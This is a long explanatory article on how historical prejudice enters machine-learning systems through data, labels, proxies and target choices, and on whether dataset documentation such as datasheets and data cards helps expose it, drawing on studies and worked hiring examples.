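# Transparency of training data and design choices as a guard against inherited prejudice in AI systems

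## How human prejudice enters a machine-learning system

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the examples are records of what people did. If those people treated applicants or defendants differently because of race or sex, the program can reproduce the difference. Algorithms may "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers", as Barocas and Selbst (2014) put it in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an early legal analysis of the problem. One proposed safeguard is transparency, which means that developers document a system's data and their design choices, measure the bias in them and publish the results so that someone can correct faults before the system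 is used.

The problem is older than the current technology. In the 1970s Dr Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to do the first sift of applications, hoping to make selection more consistent. He studied how the selection panel graded applicants and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The program marked down women and people with non-European names, whatever their academic record, because the panel had done so. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 article by Lowry and Macpherson in the British Medical Journal, reported that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race alone.

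### Learning from labelled examples

Machine learning automates what Franglen did by hand when he fitted the program to past decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains the process with a spam filter. A company gives the computer many e-mails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". These e-mails are the training data, the examples from which the model learns, and each mark is a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. The computer looks for features that go together with the label "spam", such as a phrase about weight-loss pills or a particular sending address. The set of correlations it finds is the model, which the company then applies to new mail.

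*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes a team building a loan system from 1,000 records of past borrowers, with income, debts and occupation as features and repayment as the label. The team trains the model on 600 records, uses 100 to choose between versions, and keeps 300 for a final test. During training, the computer compares each prediction with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. In symbols, it looks for the function *f* that minimizes the average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *x* is the features, *y* is the label and *J* is the penalty for a wrong answer.

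That expression has no term for whether *y* was the right answer. Any regularity that helps to predict the label reduces the penalty, whether it comes from merit, accident or prejudice. The final test offers little protection, since the labels on the 300 held-back records come from the same source. As Barocas (2019) pointed out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, models that learn from tainted examples look good under standard evaluation.

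### The points of entry

Suresh and Guttag think the usual diagnosis, that "the data is biased", is too vague to act on. They illustrate this with two invented colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more cases in women. Her data has too few women in it, so the model improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. The other builds a model to rate job candidates, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and finds that it scores women low. He also adds more women's records, but nothing changes, because his data already had enough women and the added ratings come from the same unfair source.

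Prejudice can enter a system's data before anyone collects them, because accurate data about an unequal world reflect its inequality. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of image search. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. If 5% of the image results for "CEO" showed women, the search engine would be accurate, but it would also reinforce the stereotype that CEOs are men.

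Prejudice can also enter through the choice of whom to include in the data. A group is underrepresented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the population the system will serve. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. A model can also do worse for a small group when the sample matches the population exactly. If pregnant patients make up 5% of a population, they supply only 5% of the examples, so the model has less to learn from.

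Measurement and labelling introduce a different fault, label bias, in which labels are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group than for another. Builders of risk-scoring tools for courts cannot observe crime directly, so they use arrests instead. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Suresh and Guttag see this mismeasurement as a reason that COMPAS, a commercial tool, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The error can also reinforce itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes police who patrol a neighbourhood with average crime heavily, record more crime there as a result, and so produce figures that justify further patrols. In medicine, doctors miss some conditions more often in women, so a diagnosis is a poor label for whether a patient has one of those conditions.

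The builders of a system decide which features it uses. If they leave out one that matters, the system applies a single rule to people whom it does not fit equally well. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to monitor diabetes, differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model that ignores those differences may suit no group well, even if the data include equal numbers from each. A feature kept for good reasons can also do harm if it reveals a trait that the builders meant to ignore.

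Prejudice can also enter through the choice of what the system should predict. A firm that wants "good employees" must define the phrase by something it can measure, such as punctuality. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, poorer people live further from the city centre and arrive late more often because of traffic and trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, choosing punctuality puts them at a disadvantage however well they work. Even if every record in the dataset is correct, the choice of what to predict can be at fault, as it was when an American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

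Tuning comes last, and its effects cannot be seen in a description of the data. Engineers who compress a model to make it cheaper to run can worsen its performance on rare groups, because a model with limited capacity retains mainly the most common patterns. Techniques that stop a model from leaking people's private details can have a similar effect. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tuning is a separate stage. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, called a pretraining corpus, and then adjust its behaviour in post-training.

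Post-training may be able to reverse the direction of a prejudice. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and one of white Americans, and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes only to the white-sounding name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only to the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference, 2.12 percentage points, is larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused this change. But they did not observe the post-training and tested only one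 model from 2023, so a change in the pretraining data could also have contributed. Either way, knowing only that the text contained old prejudices would not have been enough to predict which way a given model would lean.

Suresh and Guttag add two sources of bias that arise after training. First, developers may test a model on data on which its faults do not show. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common collections for testing face analysis, so a system could fail on them and still score well. Second, users may use a model for a task it was not built for, as when courts used predictions of reoffending to help set the length of sentences.

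### Two meanings of "bias"

Suresh and Guttag call "bias" a heavily overloaded term, and two of its meanings cause particular confusion. In statistics, bias is a systematic difference between an estimate and the true value, and a sample is biased if its composition differs from that of the population it represents. In law and ordinary speech, bias is unfair treatment of people.

Statistical bias and prejudice can occur separately. An image search that shows 5% women has no statistical bias if that is the true proportion, but many people would still object to it. A team that deliberately collects extra records from a small group, in order to treat that group better, makes its sample statistically biased. If clerks mistype incomes at random, the errors average out given enough data, but more data will not help if they consistently understate the incomes of one group.

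The distinction matters for transparency because the two kinds of bias need different evidence. You can find a statistical error by comparing the data with a better measurement, but to call a result unfair you also need a view of how the system should treat people.

### One hundred applicants

A hypothetical firm has the files of 100 past applicants, 60 men and 40 women. Half of each group was qualified. The firm's managers hired all 30 qualified men but only 10 of the 20 qualified women, and they hired no unqualified applicants.

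| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified | 30 | 20 |
| Hired | 30 | 10 |
| Hired, as a share of applicants | 50% | 25% |
| Hired, as a share of the qualified | 100% | 50% |

Sex is the protected attribute here, meaning a trait on which the law forbids or limits different treatment. The bottom two rows show the two most common measures of unfairness between groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which here are 50% and 25%, a gap of 25 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference counted only among people who merit a favourable decision, where the rates are 100% and 50%, a gap of 50 points.

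Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A firm can satisfy parity and still be unfair. Suppose 30 of 60 male applicants and 20 of 40 female applicants are qualified. If the firm hires the 30 qualified men and picks 20 women by lot, it hires 50% of each group, but on average only 10 of those women are qualified. It therefore hires all the qualified men but only half the qualified women, an equal opportunity gap of 50 points. A firm can also violate parity by hiring exactly the qualified applicants. If 30 of the 40 women were qualified, it would hire 50% of the men and 75% of the women, a parity gap of 25 points.

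Equal opportunity can be measured only if someone knows who was qualified, and the firm's files may show only who was hired. If being hired is used as the measure of merit, a model that copies the managers exactly will appear to accept 100% of the qualified men and women. The equal opportunity gap disappears, leaving only the 25-point parity gap as a warning. Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. The copy matches the files in all 100 cases, while a model that picked all 50 qualified applicants would differ from the files on 10 women and score 90%, so a team that chose by accuracy would choose the prejudiced model.

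A real model may amplify the prejudice in its training data. If its only features were qualification and sex, it would score qualified men at 100% and qualified women at 50%, the rates at which the managers hired them. If the firm then interviewed only people who scored above 50%, it would interview no women, even though the managers had hired half of the qualified ones. More files from the same managers would not help. Among another 40 women, half of them qualified, the managers would have hired 10 of the 20 qualified women and none of the others, so the rates would stay the same.

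The gaps should also be treated with caution because the groups are so small that each hire moves the qualified women's rate by five percentage points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) shows that noise in small groups often causes false alarms when a gap is judged by a single figure, and argues for using statistical tests instead.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

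Deleting the column that records sex would remove the prejudice if qualification were the only feature left. The managers hired 40 of the 50 qualified applicants, so every qualified person, man or woman, would get a score of 80%.

Real files contain more information than that. Suppose they also list membership in a club that 90% of the women and 10% of the men belong to, among the qualified as well as overall, and that the managers ignored it. Among qualified applicants, 18 women and 3 men are members. The managers hired 9 of those women and all 3 men, which is 12 out of 21, or 57%. The qualified non-members are 2 women and 27 men, and the managers hired one of the women and all of the men, which is 28 out of 29, or 97%. The model was not given anyone's sex, but it has learned to score members lower. If the firm interviews only those who score above 60%, 27 of the 30 qualified men and 2 of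 the 20 qualified women get interviews, which widens the equal opportunity gap from 50 points to 80.

A proxy is a feature from which a protected attribute can be guessed. Hardt and colleagues call deleting the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features contain the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) identifies postcodes, surnames and occupations as common proxies, and distinguishes single features from combinations that reveal a trait only together. Combinations are much harder to spot in a list of columns. Removing a proxy can make the model less accurate, but keeping it carries a legal risk.

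Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned from résumés sent in mostly by men. The Oman Observer's *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool* reports, citing anonymous insiders, that the tool penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the program to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that it wouldn't find other unfair ways to sort candidates, and the company eventually disbanded the team.

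Yu, Park and Moon (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *PopResume*. They built about 60,900 artificial résumés from American population statistics and asked language models to score them from 0 to 100. In 49 of the 80 tests where the résumés did not state sex or race, the trait still affected the scores in a way that the candidates' education, experience, name and home state did not account for in the analysis. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the trait from the remaining information. The résumés still included names, so the test was milder than a determined attempt at blinding, but many employers who "remove" sex and race do no more than this. In 6 of all 120 tests, effects in opposite directions cancelled out, so comparing average scores alone would not have revealed them.

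Deletion has another cost. Without the sex column, the firm can no longer calculate either gap.

### The case for transparency as a chain

Those who propose transparency as a safeguard want builders to keep and use such information, which takes six steps. The firm with 100 files would first have to record that its labels came from managers' decisions, not from a test of ability. It would have to measure the two gaps, for which it needs the applicants' sex and some independent evidence of who was qualified. It would then check whether the model shrinks, copies or, as with the club, widens those gaps. It would correct the labels or the model and check that the correction worked. Finally, it would disclose all this to a person or body outside the project, who would have to act on it, for example by refusing the system or ordering a change.

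The safeguard fails if any step fails. Even a perfect record won't help the ten rejected women unless someone measures it accurately and uses the result.

Transparency failed at St George's in several ways. Because the application form did not ask about race, the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and nobody could check what proportion of minority applicants got in. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, recommended adding the question to the form. Many staff involved in selection did not know what the program contained, and Lowry and Macpherson write that those who knew failed to report the bias. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, finally informed the commission in December 1986, more than four years after the program had taken over all of the initial selection. The school then tried to trace the people it might have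 wronged, and had offered places to three of them by the time Lowry and Macpherson's article appeared.

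## Documents that describe a dataset

Correcting a dataset requires a record of where it came from. The best-known kind of record is the datasheet, a structured document that states why and how people made the dataset, what it contains and what it should be used for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended use. The datasheet is meant to encourage dataset creators to think about their assumptions and risks, and to give users the information they need to choose a suitable dataset.

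### The datasheet, part by part

Gebru and colleagues spent roughly two years refining their form for describing datasets, which has about 50 questions in seven parts. They filled it in for two widely used datasets as a trial and gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these were mixed with practical ones, so the researchers spread them through the form instead of keeping them in a separate section as planned. They also reworded questions that were likely to get only a yes or no. After lawyers reviewed the form, the researchers removed questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

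The table applies the main questions to the hypothetical firm with 100 past applicants, whose managers hired 30 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women. It assumes that the firm answers candidly and that its files contain no independent evidence of who was qualified.

| Part | Question, shortened | The firm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose did you create the dataset? | To administer hiring. Nobody planned to train a model on it. |
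| Composition | Does each record have a label? | Yes: hired or not hired. |
| Composition | Is any information missing? | We have no test results or other independent evidence of ability. |
| Composition | Does the dataset identify subpopulations? | Yes, by sex: 60 men and 40 women. |
| Collection | How did you acquire the data, and did you validate them? | The labels are our managers' decisions. Nobody has checked them. |
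| Preprocessing | Did you alter the data, and did you keep the raw version? | We deleted the sex column from the training copy. We still have the original files. |
| Uses | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment? | Yes. We hired half of the men and a quarter of the women, and a model could copy that. |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the data? | Scoring applicants, until someone has independent evidence of who was qualified. |
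| Distribution | Will outsiders receive the dataset? | Yes, the supplier that is building our model. |
| Maintenance | Will you correct errors and tell users? | Yes. The personnel office will write to the supplier. |

The motivation part covers who created the dataset, why they created it and who paid for it. The firm's answer is already a reason for caution, because nobody designed the files to measure ability.

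Composition is the longest part of a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read its questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. The questions cover what each record represents, how many records there are, whether they are a sample of something larger and, if so, whether the sample is representative. For data about people, further questions cover subpopulations, whether someone could identify individuals, and sensitive details such as race or health.

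These questions are good at exposing underrepresentation, because an honest answer includes each group's share of the data. They are weaker on label bias, because no question requires the firm to count its labels separately for each group. "60 men and 40 women" is a complete answer to the question about subpopulations, so a correctly completed datasheet could omit the hiring rates of 50% and 25%. The question about errors may not help either, because if the clerks recorded every decision accurately, the firm can truthfully answer that it knows of none.

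The collection part is the most likely to expose label bias, because creators explain there whether they observed each piece of data directly, got it from the people concerned or inferred it from something else, and whether anyone validated it. The builder of a risk-scoring tool for courts, for example, would have to disclose that the data use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Creators also report what period the data cover, who collected them and what those people were paid, whether there was an ethical review, and whether the people in the data knew about the collection and consented to it. The period matters to the firm if, say, most of its decisions date from before a change of managers.

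The preprocessing part covers cleaning, labelling and the removal of records. The question about keeping the raw data matters because the supplier cannot calculate either fairness gap from a copy without the sex column.

Only the part on uses has a question that directly mentions unfair treatment of groups, and the answer depends on what the writer already knows. A personnel officer who had never compared the hiring rates of men and women could leave it blank in good faith.

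Distribution and maintenance mostly involve practical matters such as licences, export controls, a contact address and old versions. They matter for prejudice when someone discovers a fault late. For example, if a tribunal found that the managers had discriminated, the firm would need to know who held copies of the data.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets have limits. Creators cannot foresee every use of a dataset. Finding bias often requires demographic information that the creators lack, sometimes because privacy rules protect it. Filling in a datasheet takes time and is harder when the dataset changes constantly.

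### Variants for other data and other readers

Gebru and colleagues did not mean their list to be binding. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, noted that there was still no industry standard for documenting machine-learning datasets. Several other formats existed by then.

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text and speech in 2018. Such collections rarely have a column for sex or ethnicity, so their creators use the statement to describe the speakers' demographics, the variety of language they use, and the people who labelled the material. If the firm trained a model on cover letters, the supplier could learn from a data statement whether the writers were mostly native speakers, which matters if the model is to judge letters from people who are not. Bender and Friedman expected that readers could work out the likely effects from this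 description, without a separate question about ethics.

The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Holland and colleagues introduced in the same year, is a short standard summary of a dataset's origin, quality and possible biases, modeled on the nutrition panel on food packaging. The first prototype also displayed statistics calculated from the data, including plots of one variable against another. For the firm, a plot of sex against hiring would show the difference in hiring between men and women, which a datasheet can omit.

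Google's Data Cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues described in 2022, summarize datasets for readers with different levels of expertise. They contain explanations and reasons as well as facts, and they concentrate on what nobody could work out from the dataset itself. For example, nobody could tell from the firm's dataset that its labels are unchecked decisions by managers, because a column marked "hired" looks the same however the managers chose.

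Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset in standard fields that both people and programs, such as search engines and training programs, can read. An extension for responsible AI adds fields such as known biases, limitations and the demographics of annotators. A company with thousands of datasets could list every one whose bias field is empty. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues wrote in *TEDI* (2025) that such formats were not yet widely adopted and that applying them to older datasets would take extensive effort.

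STANDING Together, also from 2024, is an international set of recommendations for health data. Unlike the other formats, it gives duties to the users of a dataset as well as its creators. Creators should report which groups are missing or underrepresented and how they recorded traits such as ethnicity. Developers who use the data should decide in advance which groups might be at risk of harm and compare the system's performance in those groups. This addresses a weakness of the datasheet, whose writer has to guess how other people will use the data.

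### Whether documents change what people notice

Boyd ran an experiment on readers of datasheets for her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), and published it as a paper in 2021. She gave 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning a request from a fictional jewellery chain. The chain wanted software to detect faces in its shops, then to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Everyone received a sample of the training data, made up of 171 photographs that Boyd had chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people.

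Boyd assigned 11 of the participants at random to receive a datasheet as well. According to the datasheet, the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. The participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned their work. Boyd asked about ethics only in the interview afterwards, following several less direct questions.

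Ten of the 11 participants given the datasheet opened it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with 4 of the 12 participants who had no datasheet. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. This is weak evidence, because with so few people, random assignment would produce a difference at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time even if the datasheet had no effect. Participants also raised problems other than biased training data, including privacy and the danger of falsely accusing a shopper. Boyd's table lists five people with a datasheet and four without who raised biased training data, which is hardly a difference.

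Two features of the experiment may have made the datasheet less useful than it would be elsewhere. Participants without one could still look at the photographs and see who was in them, which is impossible with a table of hiring decisions. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. However, Boyd's datasheet openly described the imbalance, which many real datasheets do not.

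Asking a simple question may work about as well as providing a datasheet. The eight participants who had no datasheet and had raised no problem all named one in the interview, three before they were asked directly about ethics and five after. Boyd concludes that merely asking engineers about possible ethical issues could help a great deal.

Participants who noticed the imbalance disagreed about what to do. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, some wanted them to match the American population, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening the skin in photographs of white people, though one gave up the idea because facial features differ too. All four participants who suggested replacing the dataset had a datasheet. But a datasheet can also reassure its readers, as it did for one participant who took its existence as a sign that "some of the concerns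 about the data use have obviously been aired", but then read it critically.

Heger and colleagues studied how practitioners approach dataset documentation and what they need from it, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions about their own data. Documentation at the company was largely improvised. The participants had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know, and they did not connect the questions with the ethical risks behind them. They wanted forms that fitted their existing tools and that software would fill in wherever possible.

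A sample of fourteen people at one company cannot show how common these attitudes are. But Gebru and colleagues value the datasheet partly because they expect that writing one should make creators reflect, and the result casts doubt on that expectation. Boyd's experiment does not support that expectation, because her participants read a datasheet that someone else had written.

### How fully people complete them

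Most evidence on practice comes from Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets, which calls its documents dataset cards and offers a template with five sections. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the platform in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card, but nearly half of the cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any text. Popular datasets were much better documented, and the datasets whose cards had text accounted for 95% of all downloads.

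Yang and colleagues then looked at the cards that were not empty. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Documentation may attract users, or creators may document datasets more carefully once they have users. The researchers' program checked only whether each section heading had text beneath it.

A card can be complete in this sense and still contain little about prejudice. In the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for the general description and 33.6% for the structure of the data. When creators wrote the section, it averaged about 98 words. Yang and colleagues quote one card's warning that women made up less than half of the speakers in most languages of a speech dataset. The warning is useful, but an imbalance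 like this is the kind of fault that is easiest to find by counting.

Studies of other samples have found similar gaps. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face and three other repositories against a list of information that users should always have. Instructions for using the data were the most common item, while the processes that generated the data were very poorly documented. Label bias arises in those processes, and the firm's most important answer, that its labels are managers' decisions, is information about them. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) covered 321 dataset cards and 378 model cards, which document trained models, and found that ethical considerations received the least attention.

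Hutiri and colleagues examined the research papers, datasheets and websites that accompanied 114 datasets containing human voices. They checked each set of documents against 143 questions, such as whether it mentioned that people had consented. Only a few datasets had documentation on consent, privacy and harmful content. Creators who recorded people themselves or recruited volunteers and paid workers were more likely to cover these subjects than those who collected material automatically from the internet, which produced the largest datasets.

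The pattern was still present in the 6,481 dataset cards that Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) collected from Hugging Face in August 2025 for *AdaQE-CG*. Technical details were the most complete part, and coverage of limitations and of privacy, legal and ethical matters was the weakest. Cards were also less complete for datasets labelled by online crowds. The sample included only datasets with an associated scientific paper, so it was probably better documented than the platform as a whole.

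### The dispute over automation

Gebru and colleagues emphasise that creating a datasheet "is not intended to be automated", because automation would defeat the aim of making creators reflect on what they are doing. The practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted automation, and empty cards are another argument for it. Language models have since made it feasible.

Zhang and colleagues built one such tool. For each field of a card, a language model searches the dataset's scientific paper and web page for an answer. It then assesses what is still missing, rewrites the query and tries again, for up to ten rounds. If a field remains blank, the tool retrieves the cards of up to ten similar datasets and the model writes an entry based on them. Zhang and colleagues prohibit this for facts specific to one dataset, such as the developers' names, but allow it for limitations and ethical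 considerations, reasoning that these often apply to similar datasets too.

Borrowing entries about prejudice is risky. Suppose the firm left the field for known biases blank, and the tool filled it from the card of another hiring dataset that had too few women. The entry would look sensible, and the supplier might obtain more women's files from the firm, which would not fix the label bias. With a blank field, the supplier would at least have known that nobody had looked for biases. Zhang and colleagues mark the borrowed entries in their sample cards, which reduces the risk if later users keep the marks.

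Language models and human raters disagreed about the quality of the generated cards. Two language models gave the generated cards average scores of 4.47 and 4.48 out of 5, and both gave cards prepared by people 4.31. Two groups of human raters preferred the cards prepared by people. One group scored those cards 3.59 and the generated ones 3.34, and the other scored them 3.70 and 2.74. Relying on language models alone would therefore have misrepresented what human readers prefer.

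This comparison does not settle the argument with Gebru and colleagues over whether writing leads to reflection. Graduate students prepared the human cards from existing papers and web pages, so they were summarising other people's datasets, much as the tool did. A test would have to compare creators who fill in their own datasheets with creators who receive a finished draft, and see which group finds and corrects more faults.

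In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write model cards for 48 popular, well-documented models. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and most errors in the others were minor. The generated text differed most from the originals in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations, where a developer would warn about prejudice.

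Some parts of a datasheet should be filled in automatically. A short program can count the firm's men and women and compare their hiring rates more reliably than a clerk can, and it would reveal the 25-point gap that the datasheet questions allow the firm to omit. But no program can determine from the files alone that nobody ever checked the managers' decisions, so someone who knows has to write that down. Zhang and colleagues' tool works from papers and web pages, so it doesn't count the records or collect information from the managers.

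### No check against the data

None of these formats includes a check that the text is true. Even the studies of completeness mostly measure whether text is present. Hutiri and colleagues state that a "yes" in their system means, for example, that the documents mention consent, not that anyone gave it. They award a higher grade when the creators supply evidence, such as the message they sent to participants, but an auditor still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

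In *AI Data Development*, Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025) turn documentation into a score from −1 to 1 for each of five areas, with red, yellow and green bands. The scores come from forms that the dataset's owners fill in. An owner gains a point for reporting that people consented and loses a point for admitting that they did not, so the system can reward a false answer over an honest one. Software can check that the fields in a Croissant file follow the format, but not whether an entry about bias is correct.

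Errors in a datasheet can be unintentional. The firm's managers presumably believe that they hire the best people, so a personnel officer might describe the labels as "qualified" and "not qualified" instead of "hired" and "not hired". The datasheet would be fully filled in and consistent with the files, but a supplier who relied on it would find no equal opportunity gap in a model that copied the managers' decisions.

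## Recording the design choices: targets, labels and annotators

A personnel officer who labels applicants "qualified" when the files list them as "hired" has decided what the model will predict, perhaps without noticing. Decisions like this can bring prejudice into a system even if its builders have listed every data source correctly.

### The choice of target

The best-known example is the American health-care algorithm that, as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed, predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

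The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, and predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

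Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

The reason was that the algorithm's target was cost, a seemingly reasonable substitute for need. Sick people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and worse treatment by them. If less money is spent on one group's illnesses, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will underestimate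 that group's needs.

Comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs, its own target, would have revealed little of its racial bias. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A flawless datasheet for the claims data could also have failed to reveal the bias, since the recorded costs were correct.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm has to predict.

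A more practical test was to train three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
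| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first target and the last, although all three targets are defensible and their predictions were highly correlated. Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

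Companies normally keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders can observe unequal results but must guess at the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target through their work with a hospital that used it, and could link them to medical records. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

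A better target can also need careful interpretation. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), a study of diabetes, compared a model trained on recorded diagnoses with one trained on blood tests. Each model selected 10% of people without a recorded diagnosis for testing. The first found 32% of the non-white participants whose blood test indicated diabetes, and the second found 89%. The rate for white participants did not change. But the second model selected 74% of all non-white participants for testing, compared with 26% for the first, and only about 3% of those it selected had a positive result, about the same share as for the first model. It found more cases in this group mainly because it selected more of the group for testing. Part of the difference may also come from the blood measure, HbA1c, which can be higher in Black and South Asian people with the same blood sugar.

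A useful record of the target would state what the model predicts, what its builders want to know, and what evidence they have that the two correspond equally well in each group.

### Who labels the data, and with what instructions

The health algorithm's labels came from insurance claims. For other systems, developers pay people, called annotators, to create the labels. Many annotators are crowdworkers, who do small tasks on online platforms. Developers of systems that detect abusive posts, for example, ask annotators whether a post is offensive, and the answer can depend on who reads it.

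In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied the labels given to text in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Some of its expressions are harmless to speakers but sound rude to outsiders. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

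The researchers used software to estimate the dialect of the tweets in two widely used training sets, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. The estimated likelihood that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger (0.35). These correlations alone do not prove that the annotators were biased, because the tweets were not a random sample. The creators of the smaller set, for instance, started from a list of terms associated with hate speech.

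Models trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The model trained on the smaller set agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of tweets in English typical of white users. Judged by accuracy alone, it appeared to serve Black users better. Yet it wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Its accuracy on African American English was still high because the annotators had labeled so many of those tweets offensive that a model could score well by doing the same. The 46.3% figure also depends on the annotators' own judgments of which tweets were inoffensive.

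Sap and colleagues got better evidence about the labels themselves from an experiment with new annotators, about three quarters of whom were white. They collected ratings of 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions, with five annotators per tweet in each. With ordinary instructions, annotators said in 42.5% of cases that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when annotators were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the instructions had changed the labels. It is harder to establish whether the labels became more accurate, since some annotators may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

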